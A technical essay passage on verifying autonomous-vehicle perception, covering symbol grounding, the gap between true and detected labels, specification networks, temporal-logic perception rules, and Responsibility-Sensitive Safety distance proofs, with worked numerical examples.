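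Harnad's proposed solution ties the basic symbols to two kinds of nonsymbolic representation. An iconic representation is a copy of the pattern an object casts on the senses. It is enough for judging how alike two horses look, but not for naming them, because the patterns from horses, mules and donkeys blend into one another. A categorical representation keeps only the features that reliably separate members of a category from things people might confuse with them. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn these features from examples and feedback on naming them. Someone who had learned "horse" and "stripes" this way could then recognise a zebra at first sight from the description "horse with stripes".

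In their 2005 review of eight proposals, *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Taddeo and Floridi objected that the network gets its categories from people. They require a machine to develop meanings without any being built in or supplied from outside. A trainer who provides labelled pictures of four-legged animals has supplied the category. A network that learns without labels still needs built-in biases, and someone has to check whether the groups it finds make sense.

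Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, replied that no system can meet this requirement, including the one Taddeo and Floridi later proposed. A symbol has meaning only if its user can apply it rightly or wrongly, which requires goals, but the requirement rules out built-in or supplied goals. This is a convincing argument against the requirement, though it does not show that labelled pictures are enough for meaning. In verification the objection matters less, because an engineer wants "pedestrian" to mean what it means in the traffic rule, and that category comes from people.

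### Two labelling functions

In a specification, the labelling function L connects the symbols to the world by mapping each world state w to L(w), the set of basic statements that are true in w. For the braking requirement, L(w) contains p exactly when a pedestrian really is in the braking zone.

The car cannot compute L(w), because it receives only the sensor reading s(w). Its detector computes a second labelling from that reading. Let p̂ mean that the detector reports a pedestrian in the braking zone. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) separates the two labellings in a model of a car approaching a stretch of pavement. The true state is a pedestrian, some other object or nothing. The observed state is the class that the detector reports, which the controller treats as true.

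The requirement is about real pedestrians:

G (p ⇒ b)

The planner brakes in response to reports, so what a verifier can prove about it is

G (p̂ ⇒ b)

An engineer who writes p in both formulas has assumed that the two labellings agree.

### Which errors leave the proof intact

The labellings do not have to agree completely. Suppose the verifier has proved G (p̂ ⇒ b), and suppose also that

G (p ⇒ p̂)

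If the detector reports a pedestrian whenever one is present, and the car brakes whenever the detector reports one, then the car brakes whenever a pedestrian is present. This conclusion doesn't depend on every report being correct, because a false alarm makes the car stop needlessly but cannot violate the requirement to brake for pedestrians.

For "drive on only if the lane is clear", the harmful error is instead a false report that the lane is clear, which can cause a collision. Failing to recognise a clear lane only makes the car wait. Let d mean that the car drives on, c that the lane is clear, and ĉ that the detector reports it clear. The requirement is G (d ⇒ c), but the verifier proves G (d ⇒ ĉ) about the planner. The requirement follows from this if G (ĉ ⇒ c) also holds, meaning that the lane is clear whenever the detector reports it clear.

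Both missed pedestrians and false detections can violate the rule "brake if and only if there is a pedestrian." If the planner brakes exactly when p̂ is true, the car meets G (p ⇔ b) only if p̂ and p always agree. Badithela and colleagues require their car to stop just before the pavement cell if a pedestrian is in it, and not to stop there otherwise. Engineers usually tune safety-critical detectors to miss as little as possible, but that is not always the best choice when the car must follow both rules.

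Which perception error is harmless depends on where the predicate appears in the formula. Logicians count the negations that apply to it. Being on the left side of an arrow counts as one negation, because "if p then b" means "not p, or b". "Always" and "eventually" add no negations.

- After an odd number of negations, as with p in G (p ⇒ b), false reports are harmless and misses are not.
- After an even number, including zero, as with c in G (d ⇒ c), misses are harmless and false reports are not.
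- A predicate that occurs in both ways generally has to be exact.

The rule "never enter a closed lane" negates "closed", so the dangerous error is missing a closure. If the engineer writes "enter only open lanes" instead, the dangerous error is falsely reporting "open". In both cases, the detector makes the same mistake on the road, which is to take a closed lane for an open one.

False alarms are harmless only with respect to the formula in question. Enough of them will violate a separate requirement that the car eventually arrives. The proof about the planner must also cover the reports that the detector produces. If the environment model limits people to three metres per second, a phantom person who jumps ten metres between frames falls outside the model, and the proof does not cover what the planner does next.

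### One missed frame

Suppose a pedestrian is in the braking zone from frame 4 to frame 8 of a recording. The detector raises a false alarm in frame 2 and misses the pedestrian in frame 6. To keep the example simple, the brakes respond at once and the car brakes exactly when p̂ is true.

| Frame | p (pedestrian) | p̂ (report) | b (braking) | p ⇒ b | p ⇔ b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | true | true |
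| 2 | no | yes | yes | true | false |
| 3 | no | no | no | true | true |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | true | true |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | true | true |
| 6 | yes | no | no | false | false |
| 7 | yes | yes | yes | true | true |
| 8 | yes | yes | yes | true | true |
| 9 | no | no | no | true | true |
| 10 | no | no | no | true | true |

The statement p̂ ⇒ b is true in all ten frames, so the planner did what the verifier proved it would. The car still violated G (p ⇒ b), because of frame 6. The false alarm in frame 2 violates only the "if and only if" version.

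At ten frames per second and 50 kilometres per hour, the car travels about 1.4 metres during the missed frame. An engineer may decide that this is acceptable and require only that the car brake within three frames of any moment when a pedestrian is in the zone. The detector then needs only to report the person within three frames of any such moment, and this run passes. Alternatively, the planner can treat a pedestrian as present for three frames after the last report. This covers frame 6 but causes needless braking in frames 3, 9 and 10. Neither remedy helps if the detector never reports the person. In the Tempe crash, the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, so every entry in the p̂ column would have been "no".

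### The assumption that remains

The complete argument for the braking requirement has two premises, G (p̂ ⇒ b) and G (p ⇒ p̂). A verifier can check the first because p̂ is defined by comparing a number from the detector with a cut-off. The second contains p, for which nobody has a usable formula over sensor readings, and replacing p with p̂ would make the premise trivial. The engineer avoided the semantic gap in the planner's proof, but the complete argument has to assume the second premise, which no verifier can prove from sensor data alone. Leahy and colleagues make the more general point that an autonomous system usually keeps its own simplified picture of its surroundings, and that it is not clear how to verify that the picture matches them.

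A monitor that runs while the car drives does not have p either, but it can compare the detector's outputs over time, as *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes. One rule in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) requires that if a pedestrian's score exceeds 0.8, it must not fall below 0.7 during the next second. A monitor using this rule could catch the miss in frame 6, because the score was presumably high in frame 5. The rule does not detect misses of a person whose score never exceeds 0.8.

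Engineers can estimate how often the assumption fails from hand-labelled recordings. Badithela and colleagues start from a confusion matrix, which lists how often the detector reports each class for each true class, and use it to compute the probability that the car satisfies its specification. If a detector finds a pedestrian in 99% of frames and its errors are independent, it finds the pedestrian in all five frames of the example with probability 0.99⁵, or about 95%. The errors are probably not independent, because neighbouring frames look almost identical and a detector that misses someone in one frame may well miss them in the next.

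Kapoor and colleagues obtain a statistical version of the one-sided condition through their choice of cut-off for the distance from reference images. In each labelled recording, they find the largest distance among the frames where the predicate is true, which is the smallest cut-off that catches all of those frames. They sort these distances from smallest to largest and, for n recordings and an accepted failure rate α, choose the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. With 40 recordings and α = 0.1, that is the 37th smallest. With a probability of at least 90%, this cut-off catches every true frame in a new recording from the same source.

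In a simulated driving task, the predicate caught 93% of true "goal reached" frames with this method, up from 83% with a cut-off chosen to balance both errors. The share of its reports that were correct fell from 87% to 79%. This trade-off suits a requirement that tolerates false alarms, but a 10% chance of missing something in each recording is far too high for braking. Under the formula, reducing that chance to 0.1% (α = 0.001) requires at least 999 labelled recordings, each containing a true case. The guarantee also fails if the new recordings differ systematically from the old ones, as they might in another city. The simulator could supply the true labels because "goal reached" meant being within a set distance of a point, but people have to supply the labels for "pedestrian".

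Human annotators' labels form a third labelling, which also differs from L. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, rechecked the pedestrian labels in KITTI, a widely used driving dataset, and found at least 18% missing or inaccurate. For each box, they asked at least eleven people whether it contained a real human and at least eleven what the human was doing. They took the probability that the box showed a pedestrian to be the share who answered "human" multiplied by the share who answered "walking, running or standing", so shares of 10 in 11 and 9 in 11 give 0.74. Even the best automatic methods for finding label errors missed up to 66% of them. If an annotator and a detector both overlook the same person, testing the detector against the original labels won't reveal the error.

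### Whether the detector grounds the symbol

A pedestrian detector fits much of Harnad's scheme. It learns from images which features separate pedestrians from everything else, and the planner combines its output with other symbols, much as "zebra" combines "horse" and "stripes". The combined symbol inherits its components' errors as well as their grounding. If the detector misses a person in the braking zone, the system evaluates "pedestrian in the braking zone" as false, however accurately the car has measured the zone.

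Harnad would not say that a detector gives a verifier's symbols meaning. *Symbol Grounding is an Empirical Problem* (Harnad, 1993) describes a device that only sorts sensory input into named classes as a static classifier. For Harnad, full grounding requires a system that can do everything people do with both words and objects, and even that would not guarantee meaning. But the paper also distinguishes mere correlation between two sets of symbols from a causal connection to objects, and a detector has the causal connection. Light from a person changes the pixels, the pixels change the detector's output p̂, and p̂ operates the brakes, whether or not anyone interprets the label "pedestrian".

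*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that causal correlation is not enough to give a symbol its meaning, because it leaves no room for error. If a pedestrian detector's output p̂ meant "whatever makes p̂ true", a mannequin that triggered it would be part of its meaning, and the detector could never be wrong. The paper draws on theories in which selection or learning gives an internal state a function, and the state misrepresents the world when it fails to perform that function. On this account, a trained detector can be wrong about a mannequin, but it is less clear what function the training gave it. Training rewarded agreement with annotators, so the function may be to report what an annotator would mark, which differs from reporting pedestrians wherever the annotators made mistakes.

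Safety does not depend on whether the detector's symbols have intrinsic meaning. The condition G (p ⇒ p̂) compares only truth values, so a detector without intrinsic meaning could satisfy it. Harnad's 1990 paper similarly concedes in a footnote that grounding is strictly a problem for models of the mind, and that a machine that performs well enough without it needs no intrinsic meaning. The people who wrote the requirement decide what counts as an error. A correlation between p and p̂ would therefore be enough, provided that p̂ was never false when p was true in any state the car can meet.

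Tests measure the correlation only in the states that someone has sampled. In Harnad's 1993 example, a forager learns to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones by getting slightly sick after each mistake. Features that worked in one territory may fail in the next, and the forager then has to learn new ones. A detector moved to a new city faces the same risk, but p̂ doesn't show when the detector has missed a pedestrian. The correction has to come from outside the detector, for example from a person who labels the recording or from a crash report.

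## Trained networks as predicates inside a specification

A second neural network can also provide an outside check on the network under test. Xie and colleagues propose training a "specification network" to recognise the concept in a requirement, and using it as the predicate that nobody can write by hand. A verifier then compares the two networks on every possible image, so nobody has to label the images.

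### The stop-sign property

Suppose a network f chooses between "left", "right", "accelerate" and "decelerate" from the front camera's image x. A specification network g, trained only to recognise stop signs, outputs "yes" or "no" for the same image. The rule that the car must slow down for a stop sign becomes

if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate"

Xie and colleagues write such properties in what they call the Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language:

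{x₁ = x₂}
y₁ ← f(x₁) ∧ y₂ ← g(x₂)
{y₂ = yes ⇒ y₁ = decelerate}

The top line gives both networks the same image, the middle line runs them, and the bottom line states what their outputs must satisfy. Anyone can read the property, but the set of images that g accepts is encoded in its weights and can't be read directly.

To check the property, a program translates both networks into constraints. Most neurons in such networks compute a weighted sum and pass it through a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. For a neuron with weighted sum Y and output X, the constraints are

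if Y ≤ 0, then X = 0
if Y > 0, then X = Y

The program adds the opposite of the desired property, here that g outputs "yes" and f does not output "decelerate". A solver then looks for numbers that satisfy all the constraints together. If it finds some, they include the pixel values of a counterexample. If it proves that there are none, the property holds for every image. (In their Theorem 1, Xie and colleagues accidentally wrote "satisfiable" where their argument requires "unsatisfiable".)

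A toy case with one neuron per network shows the procedure. Let the image be a single number x between 0 and 1 that measures how red it is:

- g computes u = ReLU(x − 0.6) and outputs "yes" if u > 0.
- f computes v = ReLU(2x − 1) and outputs "decelerate" if v > 0.4.

The solver searches for an x with u > 0 and v ≤ 0.4. Since u is 0 whenever x ≤ 0.6, x must exceed 0.6. Then 2x − 1 is positive, so v = 2x − 1, and v ≤ 0.4 means x ≤ 0.7. Any x above 0.6 and up to 0.7, such as 0.65, is therefore a counterexample. If the engineer lowers f's cut-off from 0.4 to 0.2, the last condition becomes x ≤ 0.6. This contradicts x > 0.6, so the solver reports that no counterexample exists.

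Each ReLU neuron doubles the number of cases. The traffic-sign networks that Xie and colleagues tested for this kind of property had 36 hidden neurons in f and 15 in g. That gives 2⁵¹ combinations, or more than two quadrillion. Solvers avoid trying most of them by ruling out whole groups at once.

### What the solver proved

Xie and colleagues built their prototype on Marabou, an existing solver for neural networks, and ran it on 2,200 tasks with a limit of 30 minutes each. They used images of handwritten digits and ten classes of German traffic signs. They shrank the sign images to 16 by 16 pixels to keep the problem manageable. They did not train the networks to satisfy the properties.

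| Property | Digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| If g recognises class c, f outputs c | Counterexamples, except for one timeout | Proved every time |
| If the image is familiar and f outputs c, f is confident | Counterexamples | Counterexamples |
| f and g produce nearly the same numbers | Counterexamples | Counterexamples |

The proofs account for only 50 of the 2,200 tasks, one for each of ten classes in each of five sets of networks. Xie and colleagues think those proofs succeeded because the traffic signs are low-resolution.

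A less encouraging possible explanation is that g never recognises anything, which would make the property true of every f. The proofs cover all inputs, including random noise, and it would be surprising if two separately trained networks agreed on all of them for every class of sign when the digit networks never did. Xie and colleagues do not report how many real signs their specification networks recognised, so their results do not rule out this explanation. Anyone using the method should test g on labelled images before trusting a proof.

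Verifiers have become more capable since 2022. The object detector in the 2026 competition takes images with about ten times as many pixels as the traffic-sign images, and the standard query language now covers several networks at once. But the competition's detector property concerns only small changes to given images. The stop-sign property covers every possible image, so it is much harder to prove, even for networks of the same size.

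### What agreement between two networks establishes

The engineer wants the car to slow down for every real stop sign, but the verifier proves only that it slows down for every sign that g recognises. The proof gives the engineer what they want only if g recognises every real sign. This is the one-sided condition from the previous section, with g in place of the car's own detector, and no verifier can prove it, for the same reason as before.

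The table lists some possible outcomes for a single image.

| Stop sign in the image | g outputs "yes" | f outputs "decelerate" | Counterexample? | Network in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | yes | f |
| yes | no | no | no | both |
| yes | no | yes | no | g |
| no | yes | no | yes | g |

In the second row, both networks miss the sign. This is the dangerous case, and the solver can't report it because the property doesn't constrain f when g outputs "no". In the last row, the solver reports a counterexample although f is correct, because g misclassified something else as a stop sign.

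A successful proof still limits how many signs f can miss. If the proof shows that f slows down whenever g recognises a sign, then f can miss only signs that g also misses. So if tests show that g misses one stop sign in a thousand under certain conditions, f misses at most one in a thousand under the same conditions, even if nobody has tested f.

But if g is accurate enough to define the specification, the designers could install it in the car and have the car slow down whenever either network's output indicates that it should. The property would then hold by construction, without a verifier. A proof would avoid the need to run g in every car, but a network small enough for today's verifiers takes little computation to run.

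Failed proofs may be more valuable in practice than successful ones. Each gives the developers an image on which the networks disagree, and a person can inspect it to decide which network is wrong.

### Three ways to make the comparison more informative

Xie and colleagues recommend using separate training data and a different design for g. This reduces shared errors but makes a proof harder to obtain, because independent networks disagree more often.

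Xie and colleagues also suggest that regulators, or inspection bodies such as Germany's TÜV, provide reference networks. Many people could test a public reference network, and every manufacturer would face the same standard. But manufacturers could train their own networks to imitate it, including its mistakes. If the reference network missed snow-covered stop signs, a whole country's cars could pass the check with the same fault.

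Restricting the proof to realistic images deals with another problem. A solver that searches all possible images often returns noise that no camera would record. Xie and colleagues filter out such images with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image and then reconstruct it. It usually reconstructs familiar kinds of images well and unfamiliar ones badly. If a(x) is the reconstruction of x, d measures the difference between two images and P is the original property, the restricted property is

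d(x, a(x)) ≤ ε ⇒ P

Without the filter, Xie and colleagues could not find any counterexamples for the digit networks that resembled handwritten digits. Adding the filter led the solver to produce much more digit-like images.

The autoencoder used as a filter is itself a trained network, so a solver may find meaningless patterns that it reconstructs well. The filter also excludes real scenes that are rare. The autoencoder would probably reconstruct a person in a dinosaur costume badly, so the restricted property would place no requirement on the car's behavior in that scene. An engineer verifying safety wants to exclude images that cannot occur and keep unusual ones that can, but the autoencoder measures only how closely an image resembles its training data.

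Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *RBT4DNN*, use a generative network to produce realistic test images that fit a requirement. One of their requirements is that a driving network must not accelerate if another vehicle is in front, in the same lane and within 10 metres. They consider "in the same lane" extremely hard to define in pixels, because lanes curve, paint ages, and lighting and vehicles vary. So they adapt Flux, a text-to-image generator, using driving images that match the requirement's condition. Without this, Flux produced pictures in which other cars drove the wrong way and the camera's height changed.

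Mozumder and colleagues made the requirement's condition stricter than that of Virginia's rule against following too closely. They made its demand more lenient, since the network only has to avoid accelerating, so any violation of the requirement also violates the law. They generated tests for 23 requirements on four datasets and found faults. Passing these tests doesn't prove that a network meets the requirements, since it could still fail on an image that the generator never produced. The generator may also draw a car in the wrong lane, in which case a reported fault is not real.

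### Predicates made from reference images

A specification network needs its own training set for each concept. Kapoor and colleagues avoid this with Embedding Temporal Logic, published in May 2026, in which an engineer defines a concept by choosing reference images. A pretrained network, called an encoder, turns each image into a list of numbers known as an embedding. Its training tends to give similar scenes similar embeddings. If z is the embedding of the current image and Z is the set of reference embeddings, the predicate holds when

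min d(z, z′) ≤ ε, over all z′ in Z

The predicate holds when the current image lies within a distance ε of the nearest reference image. This is close to the exemplar rule from psychology, except that only the nearest example counts. The engineer can combine such predicates with "always", "eventually" and the other temporal operators.

In one example, the reference images show a robot's gripper not holding an object, and the specification requires the gripper to remain empty. The margin is the threshold, 0.409, minus the distance, so a negative margin means that the predicate is false.

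| Frame | Distance to nearest reference | Margin | "Not holding" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.327 | 0.082 | true |
| 13 | 0.374 | 0.035 | true |
| 14 | 0.403 | 0.006 | true |
| 15 | 0.427 | −0.018 | false |

An "always" statement must hold at every moment, so its margin is the smallest of the four, −0.018. (Kapoor and colleagues print −0.019, perhaps because they rounded the distances afterwards.) The violation occurs in frame 15, where the gripper does hold the object. The margin also shrinks beforehand, which gives some warning that a plain "true" or "false" would not.

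The threshold determines what the predicate means, and Kapoor and colleagues choose it using recordings for which they know the correct answers. Besides the method that guards against misses, described in the previous section, they use one that balances both kinds of error. It tries each distance in the recordings as a threshold and keeps the one with the highest F1 score:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

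Here TP is the number of frames the predicate correctly reports as true, FP the number of false reports and FN the number of misses. With this method, the "goal reached" predicate from the previous section detected 83% of the goal frames and made about 12 false reports for every 100 goal frames. That gives 166 / (166 + 12 + 17), or 0.85.

Kapoor and colleagues also report that this predicate agreed with the truth in 98.6% of frames. That is much higher than 0.85, but the figures imply that only about one frame in twenty showed the goal, so a predicate that was always false would have agreed in about 95% of frames.

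On three other tasks, which used simulated robot arms, the average F1 score was 0.817, slightly above the 0.790 of the best competing method, but the score for sorting coloured blocks was only 0.593. On recordings of real robots, the average was 0.813, and the monitor got the order of events right in four of five episodes. In the fifth, different stages of the task had similar embeddings.

Kapoor and colleagues name two main limitations of their method. It works only if the encoder separates the relevant concepts, and people cannot fully interpret the predicates. Both would matter in detecting a closed lane. A photograph of the same road without cones might lie closer to the reference image than a photograph of a coned-off lane in another city, and people could not tell why from the numbers in the embedding.

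The logic also differs in purpose from the stop-sign proof, because it monitors one run at a time and proves nothing about runs that have not happened. An engineer could in principle give a verifier the encoder and the distance formula as a specification network, but pretrained encoders are usually far larger than the networks in Xie and colleagues' experiments.

### Asking a question in words

With a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, an engineer can replace the reference images with a question such as "Is the lane ahead closed?" The predicate is then the set of images for which the model outputs "yes". The engineer needs no training set and can change the concept by rewriting the question.

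Kapoor and colleagues compared their monitor with such a model, Qwen2-VL, on the recordings of real robots. They described the desired behaviour to the model and asked whether the robot had completed it. The model's average F1 score was 0.390, less than half their monitor's. They used a two-billion-parameter model from 2024, and much stronger ones are now available, so this result is weak evidence of what current models can do.

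Size is a bigger obstacle to proof. The two networks in the traffic-sign proofs had about 5,200 weights between them, and even this small vision-language model has nearly 400,000 times as many. The model can monitor a car or label test images, but encoding it neuron by neuron for a solver is much harder.

Earlier work by Mangal and colleagues uses vision-language models to check properties of image classifiers, relying on how close the model places images and words to each other. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025) object in *Attack logics, not outputs* that this brings in the ambiguity of language, and that the model may confuse similar terms such as "circle" and "octagon". The objection also applies to driving, where a readable question such as "Is there a pedestrian?" does not settle whether the model counts someone on an electric scooter.

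Dankworth and Schwalbe prefer to read concepts from inside the network under test. A network trained to recognise stop signs often develops internal signals for redness and octagonal shapes. They attach a small linear classifier for each concept to one of the hidden layers and train it on a few labelled images, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. An engineer can then state properties such as

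red ∧ octagonal ⇒ stop sign

The next step is to search for a tiny change to an image that makes the property false. For this rule, the network must still detect "red" and "octagonal" in the changed image, but not "stop sign". Dankworth and Schwalbe prove that the outputs that violate the rule are a subset of those that count as failures in an ordinary attack on the "stop sign" output. They expect this to make the search more efficient, but in their short position paper they leave testing that to future experiments.

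A variant of the rule, that anything not octagonal is not a stop sign, can expose errors that an ordinary test misses. The network may still correctly label a changed image "stop sign" even though it no longer detects an octagon. But this rule is not strictly true of real signs, because a branch can hide most of the octagon and leave the sign recognisable.

Dankworth and Schwalbe criticise Xie and colleagues for training entirely separate networks, which takes more work and ignores what the tested network has already learned. But a specification network can catch the tested network's mistakes because it is separate. Concepts read from the tested network's own layers only test whether that network is consistent with itself. For example, if snow prevents those early layers from registering any red, the condition "red ∧ octagonal" is false and the property holds, although the network has missed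 the stop sign.

### Rules about bounding boxes

Other specification languages leave recognition to the car's own detector and start from its list of objects. Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic, introduced in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, describes the boxes, classes and scores that a detector reports in each frame, together with the number that a tracking program gives each object. With ∀ for "for every", one of its rules, slightly simplified, is

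G ∀a G ∀b (number(a) = number(b) ⇒ class(a) = class(b))

In words, for any object a in any frame, every later object b with the same tracking number must have the same class. A program can check this without knowing what the object really is.

In a six-frame clip from the KITTI driving dataset, the detector classified object 2 as a cyclist in frame 1 and as a pedestrian in frame 2, 0.04 seconds later, which breaks the rule. Object 2 is a pedestrian again in frame 4, but this time because the number 2 has evidently moved to another box. The new box is 107 pixels wide, half the width of object 2's box in frame 3, and nearly matches object 3's box in that frame. The rule detects both events but does not distinguish a change of class from a tracking error.

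The rule can also raise an alarm when the detector is right, for example when a cyclist gets off the bike and walks away. In the Tempe crash, a monitor using the rule could have raised an alarm at the first change of class, 5.2 seconds before the impact.

Many other plausibility checks need no true labels. An object should not jump across the image between frames, and a three-dimensional box should contain at least one lidar point. An object detected with high confidence should not vanish in the middle of the image unless something has moved in front of it. When the logic's developers applied this last rule to the human labels in KITTI, they found inconsistent labels for hidden objects in 17 of 21 recordings. In one recording of 390 images, the check took less than two seconds and identified three frames in which the label "largely occluded" did not fit.

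Some rules can reveal that the detector missed an object once it later detects that object. For example, a car approaching from ahead must already have been in the previous frame, slightly farther away, so if the detector suddenly reports a car nearby, it probably missed that car earlier. But a rule about bounding boxes cannot reveal an object that never gets a box, and most of the published formulas explicitly assume that the detector always detects the objects.

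### Rules about scene graphs

Traffic rules usually concern relations between things, such as which lane a car is in or who is behind whom. A scene graph represents these directly, with the objects in a scene as nodes and relations such as "is in" or "is ahead of" as labelled links. Woodlief, Toledo, Dwyer and Elbaum developed SceneFlow, a language that combines queries about such graphs with temporal logic. *STADA* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) reports that SceneFlow can express 110 of the 114 rules in a chapter of Virginia's driving code that apply to an automated car.

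The statement that the car is behind a bicycle is a question about sets:

behind_bike: ego.aheadOf ∩ Bike ≠ ∅

Here "ego" is the car itself and ego.aheadOf is the set of everything ahead of it. The statement is true if that set contains at least one bicycle. The rule for overtaking a bicycle is then

(behind_bike ∧ safe_distance ∧ F in_front) ⇒ X (safe_distance U in_front)

X means "at the next moment" and U means "until". If the car starts a safe distance behind a bicycle and eventually gets in front of it, the car must keep a safe distance, starting at the next moment, until it is in front.

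Saha and colleagues use the condition on the left side of such rules to generate tests for driving software. Their program, STADA, works out the arrangements of vehicles that satisfy the condition, then builds simulated scenes and routes intended to produce them. Across eight specifications, 80 simulations covered 12 of the 15 physically possible arrangements, compared with 5 for the best alternative. In the bicycle example, the car passed too close to the bicycle. Simulation suits such tests because the exact position of every bicycle is already available.

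Saxena, Westphal and Fränzle (2025), in *Abstract Scene Graphs*, let engineers draw the required scene instead of writing a formula. One drawing shows the car braking within 20 metres of an obstacle whose speed is 0. A monitor compares the drawing A, with its conditions D on speeds and distances, with the graph C of the current scene:

C satisfies (A, D) if some part C′ of C has the same structure as A and its measured values satisfy D

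Drawings are easier to discuss with people who do not read logic. But a drawing describes a scene that must be present, and most traffic rules apply only under certain conditions. On an empty road, the monitor finds no obstacle to match and returns "false", the same verdict as when the car approaches an obstacle without braking. An engineer would need one drawing for the situation and another for the required response. Matching can also become very slow for large graphs, and the published algorithm assumes that at most one part of the scene matches the drawing, so a second obstacle could go unchecked. Saxena and colleagues present the method as a preview, without experiments.

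On the road, both languages depend on the car's detector. If the detector misses the bicycle, the set of bicycles ahead is empty, so the overtaking rule does not apply even if the car passes the rider very closely.

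## Verified planners and driving rules that assume correct perception

The software that plans a car's movements starts from the same list of detected objects. Researchers have proved results about such planners, including that a car following certain rules never causes a collision. Each proof depends on an assumption about how the list relates to the road.

### The safe following distance

The best-known set of such rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and presented it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wanted to express the legal duty to take reasonable care mathematically, and started from common-sense rules such as not hitting anyone from behind.

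To follow that rule, a car must leave enough room to stop if the car in front brakes suddenly. In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car accelerates until it responds and then brakes as gently as the rule allows. The calculation uses these quantities:

- v and u: the speeds of the rear car and the front car
- ρ: the rear car's response time
- a: its greatest acceleration during that time
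- b_min: its weakest braking afterwards
- b_max: the front car's hardest braking

While responding, the rear car covers vρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v + aρ. It then needs (v + aρ)²/2b_min to stop. The front car stops within u²/2b_max, so the safe distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b_min − u²/2b_max

or zero if this is negative. For two cars at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and braking of 4 and 8, this gives

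d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.375 metres

Comparing the two stopping points is enough because the front car brakes harder. After the cars reach the same speed, the front car is slower, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

Whenever the gap falls below d, the rear car must make a "proper response". It may accelerate at no more than a for ρ seconds, and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof is by induction. The car starts in a safe situation, and when the gap first becomes too small, the definition of d ensures that the response prevents a collision. The response ends with a safe gap or a standstill, so the same argument applies the next time the gap becomes too small. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves this longitudinal part of RSS in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover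 for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion, and transfers the proof to Python code.

The result also depends on assumptions about other drivers. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8 m/s², it stops in 5 metres less, and the rear car may hit it. With no limit on the front car's braking, the safe distance rises to 65.4 metres, as if every car ahead were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values.

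### A lead car missing from the list

If the detector misses the front car, the planner's list is empty. The planner applies the rule in the form

G (for every car f on the list: gap to f < d ⇒ proper response)

Any statement about every car on an empty list is true, so the planner satisfies this rule whatever it does. Suppose the rear car continues at 20 metres per second while the front car, 40.4 metres ahead, brakes from the same speed at 8 metres per second squared. The front car stops after 2.5 seconds, and the rear car hits it at full speed about 0.8 seconds later, even though the planner has followed the rule.

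The rear car broke the rule given the actual state of the road, and it is responsible for the crash under RSS. The definitions therefore work for assigning blame, but the rear car could not follow them without knowing about the other car.

In describing the planner, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume a sensing state that "faithfully represents the world around us". They later list four kinds of sensing mistake: missed objects, "ghost" objects, inaccurate measurements, and wrong meanings, such as a misread traffic light. They accept that a sensing mistake can still make their car cause an accident.

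The full set of rules needs more concepts than the single-lane case. A pedestrian standing on a residential street, for example, gets a buffer of 50 centimetres, which follows from assumptions about how fast people can start and stop. At a crossing where the pedestrian has a red light and the car a green one, the car may drive at normal speed. The planner therefore needs inputs that identify pedestrians, the lanes and routes people are using, who has right of way, and the colour of the light.

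### Obstacles without kinds

A robot can avoid collisions with far fewer concepts. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016), Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues treat an obstacle as a point that can move in any direction at any speed up to V, with no class, lane or right of way. They used KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, to prove "passive safety", meaning that the robot never collides with anything while it is moving, though something may still run into it after it has stopped.

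Before accelerating or choosing a new curve, the robot must be farther from every obstacle than

v²/2b + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(½Aε² + ε(v + V))

Here v is the robot's speed, b its braking deceleration, A its greatest acceleration and ε the longest time between its decisions. The first term is the braking distance, and the second is how far an obstacle can approach while the robot brakes. The rest allows for the delay before the next decision. The proof holds for all values of these symbols.

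Without concepts, the robot must keep a much longer distance. With the values from the RSS example, and obstacles that can also travel at 20 metres per second, the formula gives about 180 metres instead of 40, because the obstacle might turn round and drive straight at the robot. RSS assumes that the front car keeps going forward and brakes no harder than its limit. If the robot knew that the obstacle was a pedestrian who moves at up to 3 metres per second, 83 metres would be enough. Knowing an obstacle's class therefore lets the robot keep a shorter distance, but the proof no longer applies if the class is wrong.

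The model uses one symbol, p_o, for the obstacle's position both in the robot's safety check and in the definition of a collision. It therefore assumes that the robot perceives each relevant obstacle exactly where it is. Mitsch and colleagues also prove a version for robots with a limited field of view, which must always be able to stop within the area they can observe. They state that such a robot "does not make guarantees for obstacles that it cannot see". This caveat covers obstacles outside the field of view, but the model does not allow for an obstacle within it that the software fails to detect.

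They also derive monitors that compare the running robot with the model and trigger a safe action, such as stopping, if the two don't match. Among other conditions, the monitors check that no measured obstacle speed exceeds V. This check can reveal an unexpectedly fast obstacle, but not one that perception missed.

### Checking each plan on the road

*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes online verification, which checks each planned movement while the car is driving. The car always keeps a verified fail-safe manoeuvre in reserve, such as braking to a stop. When the planner proposes a new movement, a program computes every place that other road users could reach and checks that the car can stay out of those places, including during a new fail-safe manoeuvre. If no proposal passes, the car carries out the fail-safe manoeuvre it already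 has.

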